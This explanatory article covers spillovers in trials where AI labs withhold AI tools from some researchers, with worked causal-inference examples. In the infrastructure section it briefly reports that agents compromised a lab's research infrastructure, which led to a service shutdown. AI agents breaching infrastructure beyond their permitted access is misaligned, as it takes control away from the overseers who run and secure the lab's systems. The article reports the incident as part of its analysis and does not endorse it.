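# Spillovers between researchers with and without AI in AI withholding experiments

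## What is an AI withholding experiment, and what does it assume about colleagues?

An AI withholding experiment is a trial in which an AI lab takes AI tools away from a randomly chosen set of its own researchers, tasks, teams or working periods and compares their output with that of the rest. Those that keep AI are called treated, and those that must work without it are called withheld. The difference in output is an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, assuming that one researcher's access to AI doesn't change their colleagues' output. That assumption is doubtful because researchers in a lab share code, experiment infrastructure and advice, and AI is now used in all three. Any effect of one researcher's AI access on another's output, helpful or harmful, is called a spillover.

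### Why take AI away at random?

AI labs use AI to build better AI. If the help is large, each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, and safety researchers and governments have less time to respond. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking this process. Some are close to bookkeeping, such as the number of researchers a lab employs or the share of its research spending that goes to computing. Others concern oversight, such as how often AI-written code has defects.

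Two of the fourteen directly concern how much AI helps. One is a set of randomised trials that compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on tasks from standard research evaluations. The other is a regular staff survey in which researchers estimate how much faster AI makes them at a given kind of task, or how many hours a week it saves. Chan and colleagues rate the survey as highly feasible and the trials as only moderately so, because skilled participants are expensive. They also warn that evaluation tasks leave out much of real research, with its vague goals, long horizons and coordination across projects. A withholding experiment would fall between these two proposals, applying the trials' random assignment to the everyday work the survey covers.

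A survey would be an easier way to measure how much AI speeds people up if they could judge this themselves, but there is good reason to doubt that they can. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a survey in May in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the measure. METR had expected speed to overstate value, but it still doubted that the gains were as large as respondents reported. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, it concluded that the lab's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. That research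 included *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which tasks took 19% longer with AI, to the developers' surprise.

Chan and colleagues add that self-reports can err in either direction. People may overrate a tool while it is new, and underrate it once they are used to it and expect more from it. Researchers may also leave a task out of their survey answers if AI has taken it over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

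Labs also have records of what their staff produce, which do not depend on anyone's judgement of their own speed, but it is hard to tell from these records what caused a change in output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the lab's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record. OpenAI also notes that its available computing power had grown a great deal since 2025, which would raise the number of experiments with or without agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This rules out the explanation that the adopters were simply better workers all along, but people may still have taken up a tool when they reached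 a project that suited it.

Even a reliable count of output has to be converted into an estimate of research uplift. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and infers that individual researchers' uplift is more than two times. The two figures differ because of economic assumptions about what extra code is worth. A randomised trial would also leave open what to count as research output, but it would remove the guesswork about what caused the difference in output.

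### Random assignment and potential outcomes

Suppose a lab has $n$ researchers, and each researcher's output is the number of experiments they finish in a month. Let $z_i = 1$ if researcher $i$ is given AI and $z_i = 0$ if AI is withheld from them. Before the random assignment, each researcher has two potential outcomes: $Y_i(1)$, the number of experiments they would finish with AI, and $Y_i(0)$, the number they would finish without it. The effect of AI on researcher $i$ is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe this effect, because a researcher can't work the same month both with and without AI.

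The average effect across the lab is within reach, however:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right]$$

If researchers chose for themselves, the keenest or most skilled might take AI, and the two groups would differ regardless of AI's effect. A lottery makes the treated group a random sample of the whole lab, so its mean output, averaged over all possible draws, equals the mean of $Y_i(1)$ for everyone. The same holds for the withheld group and $Y_i(0)$. The difference between the group means therefore estimates $\tau$ without systematic error. In any single draw, the groups could still be unbalanced. With ten researchers, for example, the five fastest could all get AI. A larger trial reduces that risk.

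Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea of potential outcomes in his 1923 work on agricultural experiments, and the statistician Donald Rubin developed it into a general account of cause and effect in the 1970s.

### The no-interference assumption

The notation $Y_i(z_i)$ assumes that researcher $i$'s output depends only on $i$'s own assignment, not on which colleagues have AI. Without that assumption, the outcome is $Y_i(z_1, \ldots, z_n)$, which can differ for each way of dividing the lab into researchers with AI and researchers without it. A lab of twenty can be divided in $2^{20}$ ways, so each researcher has 1,048,576 potential outcomes instead of two, and the trial reveals only one of them.

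The no-interference assumption collapses the million back to two. It holds that

$$Y_i(z_1, \ldots, z_n) = Y_i(z_i)$$

for every researcher and every possible draw. David Cox set out the requirement in his 1958 textbook *Planning of Experiments*: the result for one unit must not depend on which treatments the other units receive. In 1980 Rubin made it one half of what he named the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It is often harmless in medicine, where one patient's blood-pressure tablets do nothing for the patient in the next bed. Vaccines are the standard exception, because they protect people who never had the injection.

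Software is closer to the vaccine. Take two researchers, Ines and Paul, who train small language models from one shared code repository. The lottery gives AI to Ines and withholds it from Paul. In the first week Ines's coding agent rewrites the routine that loads the training data and removes a fault that used to crash some of their runs. Paul downloads the latest version of the code on Monday morning, as he does every week. He has used no AI and has broken no rule, yet he now finishes more experiments than he would have done if neither of them had AI. With invented numbers, his four potential outcomes might be these:

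| Ines | Paul | Experiments Paul finishes in a month |
|---|---|---|
| withheld | withheld | 10 |
| treated | withheld | 12 |
| withheld | treated | 15 |
| treated | treated | 17 |

If there were no interference, the first two rows would match, and so would the last two. Suppose the same table holds for Ines with the names swapped. Whichever researcher the lottery picks, the lab sees 15 experiments from the one with AI and 12 from the one without, a gap of 3. But a researcher's own access adds 5 experiments when the colleague's access is held fixed (the direct effect), and the difference between both having AI and neither having it is 7 (the total effect). Even with a properly run lottery and a thousand such pairs, the trial would give an estimate very close to 3.

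Spillovers can also slow down the colleague without AI. If Ines's agent produced many code changes that Paul had to review, he might finish 9 experiments instead of 12, and the gap between them would widen to 6 even though AI helped Ines no more than before.

SUTVA also requires that there be only one version of each treatment. If "treated" means different things for the same researcher depending on which tool they happen to get, $Y_i(1)$ is not a single number. Researchers also differ from one another in how much AI they use. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. A lab can accommodate these differences by defining the treatment as permission to use AI, so that how heavily each person uses it becomes part of the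 effect.

A change in the tool itself is harder to handle. In the RAND-led study *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), people who run such trials reported that a model can change mid-study without notice. If the change reaches all treated researchers at once, they can still be compared with the researchers denied AI, but the result describes a changing set of tools. If it reaches only some of them, the treated group is receiving two different treatments. The condition without AI must also be the same for everyone, and it isn't if a ban on chatbots leaves AI code completion switched on for some people.

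### Spillover, contamination and refusal

Paul's improved output could be mistaken for contamination, which occurs when a withheld researcher uses AI against the rules of the trial. If Paul had pasted his error messages into a chatbot on his phone, his assignment would still be $z_i = 0$, but he would have worked partly as a treated researcher does. The comparison would then measure the effect of being allowed to use AI in a lab where some people ignore the ban. If AI helps, that effect is normally smaller than the effect of using it. The lab could respond by monitoring researchers, blocking websites or restricting laptops, but none of these measures would have stopped Paul from getting the repaired data loader.

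Refusal is a different problem because it changes which people and tasks are in the trial. Paul might decline to join, or join but hold back the tasks he would hate to do by hand. In a trial of open-source developers that METR (2026) reported in February, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held tasks back. If this happens before the draw, the treated and withheld groups remain comparable, but they no longer represent the lab. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones that gain most from AI, so the estimate is too low for the lab as a whole. It is worse if Paul drops a task after learning that he must do it without AI, because the remaining tasks in the two groups then differ for reasons other than AI, and the lottery no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

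The literature does not always keep contamination and spillovers apart. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026) list them as separate threats in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. But when they discuss what earlier guidelines leave out, their example of "spillover and interference" is unsanctioned use of models, which is contamination. A lab that confuses the two may police unsanctioned use more tightly and believe that it has dealt with both.

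### How far have such experiments got?

As of December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have published a standing programme of withholding experiments. OpenAI's account of its own acceleration uses counts of agent activity, code and experiments, and reports no random withholding. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

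Internal trials may still exist. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Most of the experimental evidence therefore comes from related trials, each of which lacks something that a withholding experiment in a lab would have. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen outside social scientists access to its coding agent. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers, so the answer depends heavily on which output one counts. The control group also used AI (25% used it for data cleaning, compared with 34% of those with free access), so the trial compares more AI use with less.

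METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) studies a task closer to AI research. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The better model therefore gave a 1.8-times speed-up, but this result doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

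Google, which develops frontier models, ran a trial comparing engineers with and without AI. Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?*, a newsletter summary of the trial, describes 96 full-time engineers who each did one complex task with or without three AI features. A set task gives colleagues little opportunity to affect one another. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also removes most of the spillovers that a lab would need to know about.

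The registry entry *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* describes the trial closest in form, which ran during ordinary work over several quarters of 2024 and 2025. A large technology firm gave generative AI tools to a random part of its sales and support staff, withheld them from the rest, and then extended them to the whole company. But those employees were answering customers, with AI assistants that listened to their calls, and were not building on one another's code.

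## How does AI reach researchers who are not allowed to use it?

A researcher who is not allowed to use AI can follow every rule of the trial and still spend the day working with AI-produced work. An AI agent may have written the code they download and the script that starts their training run. A colleague may have asked a chatbot before answering their question. A researcher's exposure is the amount of AI-produced work and AI-assisted help that reaches them in these ways, whether or not they are allowed to use AI themselves.

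Frontier labs produce a great deal of this work. Before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts this into 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, summed across parallel agents and the subagents they launch. This doesn't mean that researchers get three times as much done. Running time has kept growing, and *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives a daily average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher from OpenAI's November update.

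Neither figure measures how much of the work reached anyone besides the person who requested it. An agent that spends all night on Ines's private analysis adds many hours to the count but doesn't affect Paul, while one that repairs the shared data loader in ten minutes adds very little but benefits everyone who trains a model.

AI can reach researchers who are not allowed to use it through at least seven channels. No lab appears to have measured these channels separately, so the speeds and distances in this table are inferences from how labs organise their work.

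| Channel | Effect on a withheld researcher | How soon | How far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Fixes and better tools help; bugs and upkeep harm | Hours or days; months for upkeep | Everyone who uses the file |
| AI-written infrastructure | Mostly helps; harms when it fails | On release | Whole lab |
| Colleagues' answers and reviews | Helps if colleagues have more time or better answers; harms if they stop offering help | Minutes for an answer; months for lost habits of helping | Desk and team; whole lab for support staff |
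| Common agent pipelines | Rescued runs help; wrong interventions harm | Minutes | Everyone whose runs the agents watch |
| Compute and reviewers' time | Harms when either is scarce | Hours or days | Everyone in the same queue |
| Work moved to treated people | Depends on what the lab counts as output | Days or weeks | Usually the team |
| Earlier ideas and results | Mostly helps; harms if they are wrong or make a project pointless | Days for a tip; months for a new model | Whole lab and beyond |

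### Shared code

After a reviewer approves Ines's repaired data loader and she merges it into the main version of the code, when Paul gets it depends on when he updates his copy. If his jobs always start from the latest version, he could have the repair the same afternoon. If he freezes his copy so that his results from March and June stay comparable, he may not get it until the project ends. How widely a change spreads also depends on the file, since a plotting script may matter only to the person at the next desk, while a data loader matters to everyone who trains a model.

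Google's figures suggest that Paul would find it hard to avoid AI-written code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024, half by autumn 2025 and three quarters in 2026, with human developers reviewing it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, although a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

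The spillover can be small even when AI wrote a large share of the code. The effect on Paul depends on how this code differs from what people would have written instead. If Ines would have fixed the loader by hand a week later, her agent saved Paul a week of crashes. If nobody would ever have fixed it, the agent saved him from crashes for as long as he uses the loader.

Bugs spread by the same route as fixes, and just as fast. Maintenance work builds up more slowly. Agents can write a lot of code, and someone has to read it, merge it with other people's changes, and update it as the project changes. This may be harder for Paul than for Ines, because she can ask an agent what three thousand unfamiliar lines do, while he has to read them.

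Open-source projects, in which many developers share one codebase, offer some evidence on code maintenance. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined such projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types. Output rose, mainly because less experienced, peripheral contributors produced more. But the new code needed more rework, which fell to the experienced core developers. They reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less original code.

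A harmful spillover would look much like this, with one group's extra output taking up another group's time. But the core developers could use Copilot too, so the 19% is not an estimate for people without AI. Using it may have reduced their loss, in which case a researcher without AI in the same position would lose more.

### Infrastructure that AI helped to write

Paul can't freeze the lab's central services the way he can freeze his copy of the code. Labs typically run training jobs, evaluations and data preparation on shared systems, and a new version of one of these systems can reach everybody on the day an engineer releases it. Suppose a treated engineer uses agents to rewrite the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, and the usual wait for a job to start drops from twenty minutes to five. Paul's next job also starts sooner, and he may not know that AI is the reason.

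Agents can speed up this kind of work. The Decoder reports that Google's developers and agents together completed one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. A migration moves existing software to a new system or library, often one that many teams depend on.

Infrastructure can also change the numbers a trial uses to judge Paul. If an agent has improved the filter that cleans the lab's training data, his models may score higher even though his methods are the same. Changes an agent has made to the evaluation software may also shift the scores of identical models. In a trial that counts successful experiments, either effect would appear as a change in Paul's output.

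A failure in these systems can stop work across the lab because everyone depends on them. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. (A container is a sealed-off environment in which a program runs.) It restored the service with heavy restrictions, and the computing devoted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. A researcher who relied on the service would have lost it whether or not they had used an agent. OpenAI doesn't tie the compromise to researchers' everyday coding assistants, so the episode is better evidence of how many researchers a failure can affect than of how often colleagues' use of AI causes one.

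### Colleagues who answer questions and review code

Paul asks Ines why the error in his training run has suddenly risen. She describes the problem to her agent, gets a likely cause within a minute and tells him. She might also review his code with an agent's help and catch a mistake she would have missed by herself. Paul has not used AI in either case. If the trial's rules forbid him to send questions to AI through a colleague, the first case counts as contamination, but it would be very hard to police because Ines may not say where her answer came from.

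AI may also change how much time colleagues have for Paul. If agents do part of Ines's work, she may have more time to help him, or she may spend that time on more of her own projects. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) cites earlier research in which Copilot led developers to spend more of their effort on coding and less on managing projects. If AI also leads researchers to spend less effort on advising colleagues, Paul will get less advice.

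According to OpenAI's September account, several teams there held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to spend the time on other improvements to its systems. Researchers also started fewer conversations per day in one of the main internal channels for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, they did not take their questions to another channel staffed by people. Its staff say that agents are very good at troubleshooting the lab's infrastructure, which would explain both trends.

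These trends could help Paul at first and hurt him later. While the office hours continue with fewer visitors, he gets more of the specialists' attention. Once a team cancels them, he loses a source of help that his treated colleagues have replaced with an agent. He is then worse off than he would be in a lab where nobody had AI and the office hours were still full, unless the specialists use their free time to make his experiments fail less often. He also has fewer written answers to search, because colleagues who ask an agent in private leave no public record. Song and colleagues cite research that found a similar decline on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, where AI replaced simple exchanges of information.

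None of this proves that a spillover took place. OpenAI observed that people with agents asked fewer questions, but a spillover would be a change in someone else's output. OpenAI had no comparison group, and the number of questions might have dropped for other reasons, such as more reliable systems or better documentation. Even if agents caused the entire decline, the figures don't show whether the specialists answered the remaining questions any faster.

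An answer from Ines helps Paul within minutes, but only the people who ask her benefit. Support staff serve the whole lab, so a change in their habits affects even researchers who have never met a treated colleague.

### Agents that look after everyone's experiments

AI-written infrastructure is the product of past AI work, whereas the agents in a shared pipeline work on a researcher's experiment while it runs. Suppose a lab has agents that watch every training run on its machines. Paul, who is not allowed to use AI, writes his code by hand and starts a run on Friday evening. At three in the morning a machine fails. An agent reads the error log, finds the last saved copy of the model, restarts the run on another machine and leaves a note. On Monday, Paul finds a finished experiment instead of one that stopped on Saturday.

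Paul got help within minutes without any colleague deciding to help him, and anyone with a run on those machines would have got the same help. Whether he is still "without AI" in any useful sense is debatable and depends on how the trial defines withholding.

OpenAI found that researchers' use of agents to monitor runs and give technical help grew notably between January and August. A shared pipeline would do these jobs, but OpenAI measured the amount of text the agents process, which doesn't distinguish an agent watching one researcher's run from one watching everybody's. Agents also seem better at monitoring runs than at some other engineering work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

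Even on the checks, about one in five attempts failed. Paul loses a night of computing if an agent stops a healthy run by mistake. He may lose more if it misses a broken run, because he now relies on it and no longer checks in the evening himself. Human approval can catch some mistakes, but it slows the work. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use, and everyone who depended on the pipeline had to wait for the answer.

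This channel can grow stronger during a trial. According to OpenAI's November update, agents finished 23% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in March and 46% in October. Some of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. If shared pipelines improved at a similar rate, a researcher who was not allowed to use AI during those months would have received much more help from the pipelines in October than in March.

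### Competition for compute and for reviewers

AI training and experiments run on GPUs, specialised chips that are expensive and often in short supply. If Ines's agents let her prepare twice as many experiments when the lab's chips are already busy, the extra experiments displace other work. In a first-come, first-served queue, they displace work across the lab, and Paul waits longer. If every team has a fixed allowance, only Ines's teammates are delayed. If the lab has spare chips, her extra experiments don't delay anyone.

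Spillovers can also affect the researchers who have AI. Without AI, Paul may have fewer experiments ready to run, and Ines can use the chips he leaves idle. Part of her extra output then exists only because he is in the withheld group.

OpenAI's account describes how chips were quickly put to other uses after it restricted a model. On August 7, the lab confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other model classes rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that the other classes began with nearly three times Astra's allocation and that the total fell by only about 2%.

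OpenAI restricted a class of models and left its people free to work on others, so a team may have switched its own chips from Astra to another model. This makes the pattern weak evidence that one researcher took another's chips. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution and fits what researchers reported. The comparison also covers a single week of reinforcement learning, soon after a period in which most of the Astra experiments, measured by GPU allocation, had tested new safety and security measures. For withholding experiments, it supports only the weaker conclusion that a lab with a backlog of ideas is unlikely to leave chips idle.

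Reviewers' time is scarce in a similar way, and here a small increase in submissions can cause a large delay. Suppose a team's code changes arrive at random times and wait in one queue, and that the time needed to review each change also varies at random. If $\lambda$ is the average number of changes submitted per day and $\mu$ the average number the reviewers could handle in a day, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to finished review:

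$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Suppose reviewers can handle ten changes a day, and the treated and withheld halves of the team each submit four. A change takes an average of $1/(10-8)$, or half a day, to get through review. If AI raises the treated half's submissions from four to five, the average becomes $1/(10-9)$, or a full day. Researchers in the withheld half submit no more than before, but their changes take twice as long to get through. If AI also helps the reviewers handle eleven changes a day, the average drops back to half a day.

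Song and colleagues measured this kind of delay in open-source projects. They combined public project records with GitHub's data on Copilot use from January 2021 to December 2022, and used projects without Copilot to estimate how the others would have developed without it. Copilot use was associated with 5.9% more code contributions to a project, partly because 3.4% more developers took part. Integrating a contribution into the shared code took 8% longer. More people discussed each other's code, and each commented more. Even so, the projects merged more contributions promptly than they would have without Copilot.

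The delay grew most for peripheral developers, who lack the right to change the main code directly and depend on core developers to review their work. In a lab, a newcomer without AI might therefore wait longer for reviews, and a senior researcher without AI might have more reviewing to do. Song and colleagues found a larger increase in code from core developers, whereas Xu and co-authors found that peripheral developers drove the growth. Both studies, however, found that the work of checking and integrating code increased.

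The 8% delay is an average over a whole project, so it could come entirely from Copilot users' own changes taking longer to review, with no extra wait for anybody else. Testing for a spillover on people without AI would require comparing the waiting times of developers who did and didn't use Copilot within the same project. Both studies also concern a tool that completes lines of code, whereas a modern agent can submit an entire change.

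More recent estimates suggest that much of the extra code gets held up before release. The blog post *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes work by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but the number of software releases far less. Code may be piling up in review, among other places, or developers may be writing a lot of code that nobody needs to release.

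### Work that moves to people with AI

A manager who knows who has AI will probably assign work accordingly. Suppose Ines has AI and Paul doesn't, and their team has scripts to port to a new library, which an agent does well, and experiments to design, which still need a person's judgement. It makes sense to give Ines the scripts and Paul the designs. The two researchers may also arrange this themselves, with Paul asking Ines to take on a tedious job for him.

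Handing tasks to Ines can change Paul's measured output a lot even if he works at the same speed. Suppose porting a script takes him one day and designing an experiment takes him five. If he splits a month of twenty working days equally between the two, he ports ten scripts and designs two experiments, for a total of twelve tasks. If Ines takes over the scripts, he designs four experiments. His output then falls from twelve to four if the lab counts tasks, but doubles if it counts experiments.

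AI can affect the work of researchers who are not allowed to use it when they exchange tasks with colleagues who are. These exchanges can start within days of random assignment and may increase as people learn what the agents do well. They normally stay within a team, though a manager in charge of several teams can move work between them.

There seems to be no published record of this happening in a trial at a frontier lab, but the incentive appears strong. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's November update, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A manager who values access that highly has good reason to send work to whoever has it.

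Agents also make it easier for people to do work that usually belongs to other jobs. In OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI observes that such work used to require more support from specialists. The finding shows that tasks can move to people with agents, but because these employees all had access to Codex, it doesn't show tasks moving away from people without agents.

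TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that some Google DeepMind teams could use Anthropic's Claude Code alongside Google's own models, and that this caused friction among employees. Staff evidently notice who has which tool. But every team still had some AI, and the article describes arguments over tools and strategy and does not mention teams sharing work with each other.

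### Ideas and results that arrive sooner

Over a weekend, Ines's AI agents try two hundred settings for training a small model and find one that works much better than the usual choice. She posts it on Monday. Paul, who is not allowed to use AI, copies the setting into his own project and saves three weeks of searching. He used none of her code and asked her nothing, so keeping their repositories separate would not have prevented this. The finding can spread through the lab in a day and, if Ines publishes it, to other labs.

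The finding can also harm Paul. If he was three weeks into the same search, it may make his work redundant and leave him with nothing to show for the month. The finding may also be wrong, and one mistake can spread to other work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three recent mathematics manuscripts on October 7 after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A lab whose agents produce many plausible results needs people to check them, and some of those people may be in the withheld group. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the lab's researchers and engineers, describes the validation of AI-generated ideas as a coming bottleneck for science in general.

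The strength of this channel depends on whether AI is speeding up research as a whole, and the evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI had automated some components with humans still involved. If that is right, AI can write most of the lab's code without making its results arrive much earlier. On November 29, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The October finding deserves more weight as a measurement because it came from a formal assessment rather than an interview, but it may already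 be out of date. METR's estimate for Anthropic points to a larger acceleration there.

AI's contribution spreads furthest through new models, but this is also the slowest route. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November update said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Any researcher who later runs experiments on GPT-6.2 Astra builds on those insights, including one who has worked without an agent the whole time. Insights can take months to reach researchers this way, so a six-week trial will probably end before they do.

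## Which effect is wanted, and which way do spillovers bias the answer?

Suppose a lab gives AI to half of its researchers, withholds it from the other half, and finds that those with AI finish three more experiments per person each month. Spillovers have affected both halves, so neither shows what the lab would produce if nobody had AI. The difference of three may still be a good estimate of what AI does for the person who has it, but it can be far too low or far too high as an estimate of how much AI speeds up the whole lab.

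### The effects in symbols

In 2008 the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran published definitions that distinguish these quantities. With vaccines in mind, they imagined a population divided into groups, such as villages, in which people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. Statisticians call this partial interference, as *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains. An experimenter can then vaccinate a larger share of some groups than of others, and see how a person's risk depends on their own vaccination and on how many of their neighbours are vaccinated.

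For a lab, let $\bar{Y}(z,p)$ be the average output of a researcher whose own access is $z$ (1 with AI, 0 without) when a share $p$ of the lab has AI. The average runs over all researchers and all possible draws with that treated share. Three comparisons follow:

$$\text{direct effect:}\quad D(p) = \bar{Y}(1,p) - \bar{Y}(0,p)$$

$$\text{spillover effect:}\quad S(p) = \bar{Y}(0,p) - \bar{Y}(0,0)$$

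$$\text{total effect:}\quad T = \bar{Y}(1,1) - \bar{Y}(0,0)$$

The direct effect (own access alone) and the total effect (everyone against no one) are defined as in the example of Ines and Paul. The spillover effect is the effect on a researcher without AI when a share $p$ of the lab gets it. The total effect equals $S(1) + D(1)$, where $S(1)$ is the effect of colleagues' AI on a lone researcher who has none, and $D(1)$ is the effect of then giving that researcher AI too.

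Hudgens and Halloran defined the "total effect" a little differently, as $\bar{Y}(1,p) - \bar{Y}(0,0)$, which compares a treated person in a partly treated group with a person in an untreated group. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduran villages, follows their usage. Hudgens and Halloran also defined an "overall effect", the change in the average outcome of a whole group, treated and untreated members together. Both quantities equal $T$ when $p = 1$ but can differ from it when $p$ is smaller, so a published "total effect" may not be the effect of treating everyone.

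### Which decision needs which effect?

If half the lab has AI and a manager is deciding whether to give it to Paul as well, the direct effect at the current treated share, $D(0.5)$, is the manager's best estimate of how much more Paul will produce with it. It would also help Paul decide whether to ask for access.

Paul's access may also change his colleagues' output, which matters to the lab as a whole. The lab gains less than Paul does if his agents clog the job queue, and more if they repair shared code. A decision about one person's access can therefore rest on the direct effect alone only if the decision-maker cares just about that person's output, or has reason to think that the effect on colleagues is small.

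Anyone who wants to know how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as a government worried about how soon the next generation of models will arrive, needs the total effect. The total effect compares the lab's progress with the progress the same lab would make without AI, where nobody would download an agent's bug fix or wait behind an agent's experiments. The direct effect can't provide this comparison at any treated share, because it always compares a researcher who has AI with one who doesn't in the same lab.

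### Two labs with the same gap

Suppose each researcher's monthly output follows this rule, with invented numbers:

$$\text{output} = 10 + 3 \times (\text{own access}) + g \times (\text{treated share of the lab})$$

The number $g$ is the spillover on each researcher when the whole lab has AI. It is positive if colleagues' AI helps and negative if it harms. Here are two labs that each treat half of their researchers:

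| | Lab with $g = 2$ | Lab with $g = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Treated researchers' output | 14 | 12 |
| Withheld researchers' output | 11 | 9 |
| **Measured gap** | **3** | **3** |
| Output if everyone had AI | 15 | 11 |
| Output if no one had AI | 10 | 10 |
| **Total effect** | **5** | **1** |

When half of each lab's researchers have AI, the spillover adds 1 to everyone's output in one lab and subtracts 1 from everyone's in the other. It cancels out when each lab subtracts the average output of researchers without AI from the average of those with it. The difference is 3 in both labs, even though AI raises average output five times as much in one lab as in the other.

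Converting the results into speed-ups makes them more misleading. Dividing treated by withheld output gives 14/11, or 1.27, in the lab with helpful spillovers and 12/9, or 1.33, in the lab with harmful ones. The true speed-ups are 1.5 and 1.1, so ranking the two labs by their trials would put them in the wrong order.

Levels of 14 and 11, rather than 12 and 9, identify the total effect only if we already know that output without any AI would be 10, which the trial does not measure. A lab with a baseline of 12 and $g = -2$ would also see 14 from its treated researchers and 11 from the rest, as would a lab with a baseline of 11 and no spillovers. These results are therefore compatible with a total effect of 5, 3 or 1. More participants would only make the estimates of 14 and 11 more precise. Records from before the lab had AI are a poor substitute for the missing baseline, because computing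 power, staff and research problems have changed since then.

The rule also gives the effect of one more licence on the lab's output. In a lab of 100, giving Paul AI raises his own output by about 3 experiments a month. It also raises the treated share by one hundredth, which changes each of the 100 researchers' output by $g/100$ and the lab's output by $g$ in total. The lab gains $3 + g$, which is 5 with $g = 2$ and 1 with $g = -2$. If $g$ were $-4$, the lab would finish one fewer experiment a month even though Paul would finish about three more.

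### When the gap is too small and when it is too large

Under this rule, the gap equals the total effect minus $g$. Shared benefits such as repaired code, better infrastructure and earlier results make $g$ positive, so the gap is too small. Competition for chips and reviewers makes $g$ negative, so the gap is too large.

Many spillovers don't affect the two groups equally, however. If Ines's agent explains an error to Paul, that helps Paul, but it would be worth little to a colleague who could ask an agent directly. To allow for this, let $g_1$ be the spillover on researchers with AI and $g_0$ the spillover on those without, each multiplied by the treated share $p$ as before. The gap becomes $3 + p(g_1 - g_0)$ and the total effect becomes $3 + g_1$. Subtracting one from the other gives the bias:

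$$\text{gap} - \text{total effect} = -\left[\,p\,g_0 + (1-p)\,g_1\,\right]$$

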